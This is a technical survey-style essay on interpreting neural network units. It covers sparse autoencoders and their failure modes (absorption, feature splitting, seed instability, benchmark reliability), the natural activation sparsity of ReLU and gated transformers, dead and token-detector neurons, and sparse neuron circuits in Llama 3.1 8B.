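To explain a unit, a person usually collects inputs on which it fires and looks for what they have in common. This is manageable if the unit fires rarely. In a sample of a million tokens, a unit that fires on 1 token in 10,000 fires about 100 times, and a person can read all 100 passages. A unit that fires on half of all tokens fires 500,000 times, so a person can read only a small selection. Rare firing lets a person check a proposed explanation against every passage in the sample on which the unit fired. This approach assumes that the sample resembles the inputs of interest and that the passages share something a person can put into words.

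A single input is easier to explain when few units are active at once. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, so if 20 latents are active, 20 names and 20 strengths describe the input. This works only if the names are right and the sum is close to the original vector, because the explanation leaves out whatever the sum does. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also require that each feature's effect on later layers fit its name.

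So far, the directions could be any convenient set. A stronger claim is that sparsity can find the directions the network itself uses.

### How sparsity can pick out directions

A low reconstruction error cannot establish that a dictionary is the right one. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out, if $y = Az$ then also

$$y = (AM)(M^{-1}z)$$

for any invertible matrix $M$, so a different dictionary with different codes produces exactly the same activations.

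Suppose a network has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one is active at a time. Two of its activation vectors are (2, 0) and (3, 4). A dictionary of the coordinate axes reconstructs both perfectly, with codes (2, 0) and (3, 4). The true dictionary, which contains the two feature directions, also reconstructs both perfectly, with codes (2, 0) and (0, 5). But the true dictionary needs only one active unit for each vector, while the axes need two for (3, 4). Up to order and scale, the true dictionary is the only one with two directions that can reconstruct every activation vector with a single active unit.

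This becomes harder when there are more features than dimensions. Even with a known dictionary, two different codes with at most $k$ active units each produce the same activations if the dictionary maps their difference, which has up to $2k$ nonzero entries, to zero. In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, the directions sum to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. Forbidding negative activations, as ReLU does, removes this ambiguity. Codes with at most $k$ active units are unique if every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent.

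Suitably random directions meet this kind of condition with few dimensions, on the order of $k \ln(n/k)$ for $n$ features with $k$ active at once. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate about 920 dimensions. Reading every feature off with a linear map would take about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, enough for a nonlinear method but not a linear one. These figures set the unknown constants to 1. In their simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still below 4,096.

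If the dictionary must also be learned, the data must be varied. When two features always fire together at a fixed ratio, one merged direction describes the data with fewer active units, and no amount of data will separate them. Training must also find the sparse solution, which the theory doesn't guarantee for an autoencoder.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial activations. The activations were built from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder captured about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features to a cosine similarity of 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of them, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka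 autoencoders recovered 7–9%, almost all very common features, although all four captured about 71% of the variance.

The test is hard because recovering the codes would take about 200 dimensions, by the threshold from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations. But the TopK result shows that the directions could be found in the easier version. The other three autoencoders had the right dictionary size and $L_0$ target and reconstructed the inputs fairly well, but they learned the wrong directions.

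### Sparse units with several meanings

A unit that rarely fires can still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but many of the neurons were polysemantic anyway.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss is

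$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, so training favours it.

This depends on the cross-entropy loss used for language models. Under squared error, guessing evenly among $n$ possible tokens gives a loss of $1 - 1/n$. The neuron for A alone then has an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as the neuron for A and B. Bricken and colleagues concluded that forcing a language model's own activations to be sparse would not make it monosemantic. They instead trained autoencoders, which use a squared-error loss, on finished models.

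### Scores for features and neurons

The main early evidence came from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors. One of them then scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He read examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations but respond to unrelated things at weaker ones. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it.

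Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the explanations to guess which output tokens a unit promotes, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. The second test is stronger evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, with no information about their effect on the output. Still, the model being studied was tiny, the human scores came from one author, and the analysis left out 460 latents that never or almost never fired.

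The features also have to account for most of what the layer does. Replacing the layer's activations with the 4,096-latent reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. Gao and colleagues, who study TopK autoencoders, warn that this kind of percentage overstates the quality of residual stream reconstructions, because deleting the stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2%, even though substituting its reconstruction raises the loss to that of a model trained with much less compute.

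Gao and colleagues used four measures of quality: the loss after substitution, the recovery of expected concepts, the existence of simple explanations, and whether removing a latent affects only a few output tokens. To test for expected concepts, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. To test for explanations, they searched for short token patterns that match a latent's activations, and checked both how many activations each pattern catches and how often it is wrong. An explanation can do well on only the first check. For one latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" scored well on that check even though it also matches many inputs on which the latent doesn't fire.

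Increasing the total number of latents generally improved all four measures. Allowing more latents to be active at once made them harder to describe with token patterns, but it improved the recovery of expected concepts and made the effects of removing a latent more focused. These trends did not hold when the number of active latents approached the number of channels in the residual stream.

How nameable a latent is also depends on what the network has to predict. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on MLP outputs and compared them with transcoders that had the same number of latents and the same TopK limit. They also tried skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. The model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested the explanations. In the detection test it judges whether a passage activates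 the latent, and in the fuzzing test it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that do. These are the results for the language model Pythia 160M with 32 active latents:

| | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder scored about 4 points higher on both explanation scores. Since activation $L_0$ was the same throughout, extra sparsity can't explain the difference. The study also cites earlier work in which researchers set all but the most active neurons in each layer to zero. This left fewer neurons to explain, but they still scored much worse than autoencoder features.

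The benchmarks used to evaluate sparse autoencoders also need testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the measures in SAEBench by rerunning them with new random seeds, tracking their scores during training, and applying them to artificial data with known features. Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, which both record how classifiers respond when the latents most relevant to a concept are switched off, did badly. At some settings both scores fell as training progressed, and Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

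Automated explanation scores were steadier, and a gap of about 0.016 between two autoencoders was enough to rule out noise from reruns. The gaps in Paulo and colleagues' comparison are well above this, though their scoring procedure was somewhat different. But Chanin could not check explanation scores against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished close variants of one design, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

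### Absorption

Training rewards codes with few active latents, and sometimes the code with the fewest is misleading. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" in the direction (1, 0) and everything else specific to the word "short" in the direction (0, 1). Ignoring all other features, "sun" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for "short". But because "short" always starts with S, the second direction can change to (0.71, 0.71), which points along (1, 1). The second latent can then represent "short" by itself, while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive.

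| Word | Code with separate features | Code after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. For "short", absorption cuts the number of active latents from two to one and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, so training that penalises either quantity favours absorption. With TopK, absorption frees a place for another latent. A one-pass encoder can also produce this code, because weights of (1, −1) switch the "starts with S" latent on for "sun" and off for "short".

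If 5 in 100 words starting with S are "short", the "starts with S" latent fires on the other 95 and nothing else. Someone reading its activations would see only words starting with S and have no reason to doubt the label, unless they looked for S words that don't activate it. Experiments can also mislead, because switching off this latent does nothing on "short", even though the model still represents the initial S there, in the direction of the latent for "short".

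Chanin and others drew attention to this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024. In their example, as Paulo and colleagues describe it, a latent for words starting with L may stay off on "lion" because a latent for "lion" covers it. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in autoencoders, though their results were noisy. They regard absorption as a separate problem that other designs, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, could reduce.

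The toy example shows why those might help. If the early part of the dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, that latent has to approximate (1, 1) alone. The squared error is 1 if it fires and 2 if it doesn't, so absorption now increases the error. This works only if the general feature comes early in the order and the specific one later.

### Features that change with the dictionary

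Bricken and colleagues found that existing features split when they trained a larger dictionary. With 512 latents, one feature covered text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). With 4,096, three features together covered roughly the same text, and with 16,384 there were many more. In one larger dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. This splitting suggests that sparse training doesn't find the network's own features, because a larger dictionary would then add missing features and leave the existing ones unchanged.

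Leask and others titled a 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. Canonical units would be a single set of features that any good analysis would find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the paper as evidence that autoencoders do not faithfully represent a model's computations. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random seed. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". If the data had one best sparse dictionary and training always found it, two runs would produce the same latents, apart from their order, so at least one of these conditions must be false.

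Bricken and colleagues offer a more favourable account of splitting. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, arranged in clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary represents each cluster with a broader feature. The number of latents would then determine how finely the dictionary divides the clusters. They also matched four features, for Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew, between two transformers trained from different seeds, with activation correlations of 0.85 to 0.92.

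This account fits the base64 features well. It could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, if two runs divide the same clusters differently. But the four matched features are unusually clear cases, so most of the dictionary could still fail to recur. A feature that recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes is more likely to belong to the model than one found in a single run.

### Random networks and random directions

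*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that an autoencoder can also find nameable features in an untrained network. Each position in a text holds one token out of a large vocabulary, so token identity is already a very sparse cause of the network's activations, and a random network carries it forward in scrambled form. An autoencoder that recovers the word "nature" from these activations has found a real property of the data that the network didn't learn.

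Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer. The autoencoder still found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The rest fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training adds structure beyond that of the text. They also argue that a feature's effects on the output must come from the model, since the autoencoder has no access to them. In the trained model, removing a feature lowered the probability of the expected tokens, and fixing it at a high value produced text that fit its label. Unlike an explanation score based only on when a latent fires, these tests answer the objection.

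*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested restricted autoencoders on a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. With BatchTopK, this version's latents scored 0.88 for automated explanation, compared with 0.90 for normal training. Across the main tests, the restricted versions reached 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for editing facts, while normal training reached 0.72 on both.

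Calling these directions "random" is an overstatement, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The differences from normal training were larger when the decoder was completely frozen. With JumpReLU, the share of variance captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and with BatchTopK, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Sparse probing with a single latent still reached 0.70 with BatchTopK, the same as with normal training. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. In Chanin's reruns, a gap of less than 0.035 on this test could also be noise.

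So a good sparse probing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's features. Reconstruction and editing tests do distinguish the fully frozen decoder from the trained one. The study criticizes how researchers evaluate autoencoders but does not reject autoencoders themselves.

### Autoencoders against probes

In 2025 several groups compared autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks, and Chanin summarises their results. One such tool is the linear probe, a classifier trained on raw activations with labelled examples, for instance to detect whether a text is in French. Kantamneni and others found that probes on autoencoder latents did worse than plain logistic regression on raw activations when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test inputs differed from the training inputs. Wu and others found that steering a model with autoencoder features worked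 less well than prompting or using the difference between two average activations. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results and said in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising SAE research".

An autoencoder computes its latents from the activations, so the latents cannot contain more information than the activations do. They could still organize that information in a way that lets a classifier learn from fewer examples or work better on new inputs. Kantamneni and others tested for both benefits, so their negative result counts more against the latents than a loss on an ordinary benchmark would.

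One reply is that probes and autoencoders serve different purposes. A probe requires someone to name the concept and supply labels, while an autoencoder can help people find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. This is fair, but it gives up the hope many people had that autoencoder features would also be the best tools for detecting and changing what a model does.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that probes have their own weakness, which appears when familiar features occur in new combinations. Suppose a linear probe must detect whether feature 1 is strong. In training, feature 2 occurs with feature 1 and with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. When several features share too few dimensions, the probe can do well on the training combinations by relying on feature 2, then fail when feature 1 appears with feature 3. Sparse coding should avoid this because it identifies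 the features present in each input separately.

In simulations with up to 10,000 features, sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations. With a dictionary learned by classical methods and no more than 500 features, it was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

Replacing the autoencoder's one-pass encoder, which has an amortisation gap, with full optimisation on the same dictionary barely helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong and better inference can't correct them. With 5,000 features, the classical method also learned a poor dictionary. This reply therefore supports sparse coding more than it supports autoencoders, and it leaves open how to learn a good dictionary at the size of a real model.

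The differences were small on real models. Across eight text classification datasets, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% on Gemma 2 2B activations, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. On Pythia 70M, sparse coding averaged 92.4%, while autoencoders and probes both averaged 92.2%. None of these datasets withholds known combinations of concepts, so nobody has yet shown that sparse coding has the same advantage on natural text as it had in the simulations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) devotes part of its survey to problems such as absorption, splitting and instability across seeds.

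### What the list leaves out

Even if all these problems were solved and a reader had a short, correct list of active features for every input, the reader would know what the layer represents but not how the network computed those features.

Two networks might compute a feature for French text differently, one from accented letters and the other from common words such as "les". If every French passage in the sample contains both, the feature has the same activations in both networks. An autoencoder trained on these activations would find the same direction, and a reader would give it the same name. The networks would behave differently on French typed without accents, but a reader couldn't predict this from the sampled activations. To find the difference, the reader would have to change the input or look at the weights.

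Paulo and colleagues raise a related objection, that autoencoders compress activations instead of modelling what a component does. A transcoder models the component, but its weights are dense. If an earlier layer has a dictionary of 32,768 features, each may contribute to a given transcoder latent, so a reader who has named the latent still has up to 32,768 connections to check.

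## Sparse activity in models not trained for it

The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers may fire rarely enough to study one by one. Because they are part of the model itself, interpreting them would require no added network and introduce no reconstruction error. Many neurons become sparse in ordinary training, without any penalty or limit on activity. How sparse they are depends on the activation function and, in newer models, on how small an activation must be to count as zero.

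### Exact zeros and thresholds

Leaving out biases, an MLP layer with ReLU computes

$$\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of the input $x$ with its incoming weights $k_i$. It then adds its outgoing weights $v_i$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. If the dot product is negative, the activation is exactly zero and the neuron adds nothing. With random weights, the dot product is positive about half the time, so about half of the neurons in an untrained layer are active.

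Many later models use smoother activation functions than ReLU. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) write the common ones as a single family, $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. SiLU has $\beta = 1$, GELU is close to $\beta = 1.7$, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. For any finite $\beta$, the output is zero only when $x$ is zero. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so a SiLU layer has small values where a ReLU layer has zeros.

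Gated layers complicate this further. In the SwiGLU design, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies their results:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. According to *Prox* (2026), this remains the most widely used gated design, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A small gate value doesn't guarantee a small activation. If the gate's input is −5 and the other factor is 10, the neuron's activation is −0.33. If the gate's input is 1 and the other factor is 0.1, the activation is only 0.07, even though the gate is far more open.

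Calling such a layer sparse therefore requires a threshold. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total and set the rest to zero. The vector (4, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2) is then 75% sparse at $p = 0.8$, 50% sparse at $p = 0.9$ and not sparse at $p = 0.99$. To avoid an arbitrary choice of $p$, they report critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy. Critical sparsity measures how much activity a model can do without, unlike a count of ReLU zeros, which gives the number of neurons that are off.

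### How sparse ordinary models are

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted nonzero activations in ReLU versions of T5, a language model, and ViT, an image model. In T5-Base, about 50% of activations were nonzero before training. After training, the average was 2.7%, or roughly 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The first and last few layers were usually denser than the middle ones. Sparsity was about the same on training text and new text, and a tenfold difference in the number of training images had little effect on ViT's sparsity.

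Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. But when Li and colleagues made the layers wider, the number of active neurons per token rose even as the percentage fell. Someone explaining what the model does on a single token has to account for each active neuron, so the wider model is harder to explain in this respect despite being sparser.

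These averages could also arise if a few neurons always fired and many never did. Li and colleagues checked this in the first layer of a T5-Base model, using about 410,000 tokens. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than 10% of tokens, and a few fired on about half. Every neuron fired, the rarest on about 0.001% of tokens, or about four times. Most neurons in this layer therefore fire rarely across tokens, in addition to the layer being sparse on each input.

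Mirzadeh and colleagues compared a ReLU model with two models that use smooth functions. They then replaced the smooth functions with ReLU and trained the models on another 30 billion tokens:

| Model | Original function | Zeros before | Zeros after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | 97% | – | 59.8% | – |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
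| Llama 7B | SiLU, gated | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The distribution of values before the activation function hardly changed during the extra training, so most of Falcon's neurons already had negative values on a typical token. GELU turned these values into small numbers instead of zeros. The near-total lack of zeros in the original model is therefore little evidence of how selective its neurons are.

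The loss in accuracy may be larger in other models. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU brought its activations back to 80% zeros, but the model was not competitive unless the researchers also used their own training method.

Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity generally rises with model size in the gated models Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5, though it varies considerably between tasks. Critical sparsity was highest for the product of the gate and up-projection, which is the neuron's activation. It was about as high for the layer's input vector as for the gate, at least in models below roughly 30 billion parameters. No activation function pushes the entries of this input vector towards zero, so high critical sparsity can reflect redundancy as well as inactive neurons.

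Some methods impose sparsity on gated layers. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) multiplies the activations by a mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ neurons, and defines sparsity as $1 - k/n$. The designer chooses this number, so it is not comparable with the 97% sparsity that emerged in OPT without training for it.

### Why training switches neurons off

Data and labels affect how sparse a model's activations are, but neither alone accounts for the sparsity. To test whether sparse activations reflect the simple structure of natural data, Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with random labels and, separately, on images made of random pixels. In both cases, every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They also tested whether sparsity arises because large models have more capacity than they need to fit their data, by training on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the model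 never saw the same example twice. Some middle layers became denser, with 10% to 20% of neurons active, but this is still far below the 50% of an untrained network.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training process, and prove a result about its first steps. Let $p_i$ be the value of neuron $i$ before the ReLU, so that the output is $f = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)$. With target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12\|f - y\|^2$, the derivative for an active neuron is

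$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = v_i \cdot (f - y) = v_i \cdot \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p_j) \;-\; v_i \cdot y.$$

At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random, with mean zero and no correlation between neurons. Averaging the gradient with respect to $p_i$ over these weights leaves only the neuron's product with itself, $p_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2$. This is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower $p_i$. An active neuron in an untrained network adds a random vector to the output, which usually increases the error. The same holds for the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

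The proof no longer applies once training has made the outgoing weights depend on the targets. Under squared error, the average push is also proportional to $p_i$, so it weakens as the activation approaches zero. The proof therefore better explains why activations shrink early in training than why most end up at exactly zero. In T5, the share of active neurons did fall early and then level off.

Another proposed cause is that training favours flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. For a network with one output, $f = \sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x)$, the squared derivatives of $f$ with respect to all weights add up to

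$$\sum_{i \text{ active}} \big[(k_i \cdot x)^2 + v_i^2\,\|x\|^2\big].$$

When the network fits an example exactly under squared error, the total curvature of the loss is proportional to this sum. Inactive neurons add nothing to the sum, so switching neurons off makes the minimum flatter. But smaller weights would also make it flatter, and the formula doesn't show that training switches neurons off for this reason. Szatkowski and colleagues cite 2023 work by Andriushchenko and others and by Peng and others for theoretical explanations of the sparsity.

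A similar argument is that models become sparse because sparsity makes them robust, since a small disturbance in the input can't pass through a neuron that stays off. Li and colleagues trained a ViT that keeps only the 128 largest activations in each MLP layer. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% for a ViT without this limit. It scored 42.3% rather than 39.5% when random noise was added to the images, and 30.8% rather than 25.4% when 80% of the training labels were wrong. These results are good evidence that imposed sparsity makes a model more robust, but weak evidence that robustness causes sparsity in models where nobody imposed it.

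In experiments, neurons also become sparse when a network is trained on random pixels and labels. Such data contains no concepts to learn, so sparsity alone is not evidence that a neuron has a meaning.

### Dead neurons and readable neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied what individual neurons respond to in the OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. The neurons easiest to interpret were token detectors, which fire on one to five particular tokens whatever comes before them. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and these tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. A label that names these tokens therefore has few false positives or false negatives, unlike the label of a latent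 affected by absorption.

One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model detects "weather" in its various spellings. Its outgoing weights promote possible next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppress "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, apparently to remove the current word from the residual stream and make room for the next. A reader can name both what activates such a neuron and what it does. Other neurons detect sequences of two or three tokens.

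The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. They make up only about 0.2% of its neurons, since it has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons each. Most are in the first half of the network, which is the sparser half. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle simple patterns, such as words, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons, while later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

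Some neurons respond to position instead of content. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each fire in their own set of position ranges, and together they cover the whole 2,048-token context. The passages on which one of these neurons fires would share no common topic, even if the neuron switches on and off cleanly. The larger models encode position less explicitly.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Activation sparsity directly gives removable weights only when a ReLU neuron is dead. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x) = 0$ for every input, deleting both $k_i$ and $v_i$ doesn't change the network's output. Each neuron in this model has 9,216 incoming and 9,216 outgoing weights, so a layer in which 70% of neurons are dead could lose about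 476 million of its 679 million MLP weights.

A neuron that fires on only one token in 100,000 can't be removed in the same way as a dead one, because it uses all its weights on that token. Voita and colleagues point out that even a neuron that didn't fire on any of 20 million tokens might fire on something rarer. If the tokens were independent, that result would still be compatible with a firing rate of about 1 in 7 million. Deleting dead neurons also leaves the remaining weights as dense as before, since each remaining neuron reads from all 9,216 channels of the residual stream.

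Neurons with smooth activation functions don't go silent in this exact sense, but we can look directly for weights that are close to zero. *Stochastic activations* found that many rows in the first matrix of its MLP layers had a length below a thousandth of the average. A neuron with such a row receives almost no input through it and can probably be removed just as easily as a silent one.

Not all ReLU transformers have dead neurons. Li and colleagues found none in T5, and the 350-million-parameter OPT model has none either. Voita and colleagues note that this model, unlike the other OPT models, applies LayerNorm after each block instead of before it. A small design choice can thus determine whether a network has these easily deleted neurons. The 350-million-parameter model also lacks the sparse response to particular tokens found in the other OPT models.

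### Contributions are sparser than activations

An active neuron may have no effect on the output of interest. A common measure of its contribution is its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. For example, if four neurons each have an activation of 3 and the derivatives are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, their contributions are 3, 0.3, 0 and 0.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared the sparsity of activations and contributions in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they measured how much each channel, a unit that responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image, contributed to the score of the top class. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.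 In the four-neuron example, the index is 0 for the activations and 0.91 for the contributions. In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations at every layer they measured, and the contributions became sparser with depth.

Some of this gap may come from how they summed contributions. A channel can support a class in one part of the image and oppose it in another, and these effects cancel in the sum. ReLU activations can't be negative, so they never cancel. This would matter most in early layers, where a channel's positive and negative effects were similar in size.

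Interventions provide stronger evidence. Melander and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels most important in the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. Groups based on activations required removing more channels for a comparable effect. The contribution-based groups also matched image classes better than single channels did, so the few channels that contribute most are not necessarily interpretable on their own.

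A neuron's contribution is always relative to an output. A neuron that contributes nothing to the score for "black widow" may be essential to the score for "panda", so each output needs its own list of contributing neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used contributions to find small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, even though it is a gated model whose activations are almost never exactly zero. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" higher than "has". The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's outputs for the right and wrong verb forms.

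They scored every neuron at every token position on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit $C$. They then set all other neurons to their average activations and measured, on 40 new pairs,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every neuron set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the preference for the right verb. The completeness score applies the same formula to the neurons outside the circuit, and should be 0.

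About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits made of autoencoder features from *Llama Scope* were about as large for the same scores, although prior work had found neurons to be much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference from prior work to two choices, one of which is where to measure activity. Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output in the coordinates of the residual stream, where no basis is privileged. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

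The other choice was RelP, the method for calculating contributions. It holds each attention pattern, normalisation factor and SiLU multiplier constant at its value for the current input, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the resulting derivative. In a gated layer, the two factors both depend on the input, so this would count their product twice, and RelP divides by 2 to correct for it. The main results on neurons also held for Gemma 2, in tests with an older attribution method.

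Some researchers suspect that ablating many neurons at once can make a small circuit look sufficient when it is not. Suppose five neurons contribute +4, +3, +2, −3 and −4 to the score, for a total of +2. Keeping only the +2 neuron reproduces the total, so its faithfulness is 1. The other four sum to zero, so its completeness is 0. Both values are perfect, even though each of the four deleted neurons affects the score more than the one that remains. A better test would ablate many subsets of the neurons outside the circuit. Removing only the −4 neuron, for example, would raise the score from 2 to 6.

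Arora and colleagues keep the highest-scoring neurons and don't search for sets whose effects cancel, so their circuits are less exposed to this problem than those from a method that optimises which nodes to keep. But their test ablates everything outside the circuit together, so it can't rule the problem out. It also holds all other neurons at their average activity. A 200-neuron circuit therefore explains how the model distinguishes singular from plural, but the rest of the model may still be needed to produce a verb at all.

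Changing only a few neurons avoids the cancellation problem. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that were always active and found 257 others that passed the threshold for inclusion. They manually picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" altered the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

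The addition task shows that individual neurons can still be hard to interpret. Using 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose contributions track the last digit of the answer. One neuron's contribution almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from all others, but its automatic description is about the word "and" in lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents. These neurons may well respond to lists and years in ordinary text, but their role in addition became clear only after the researchers fixed the task and sorted the answers by digit.

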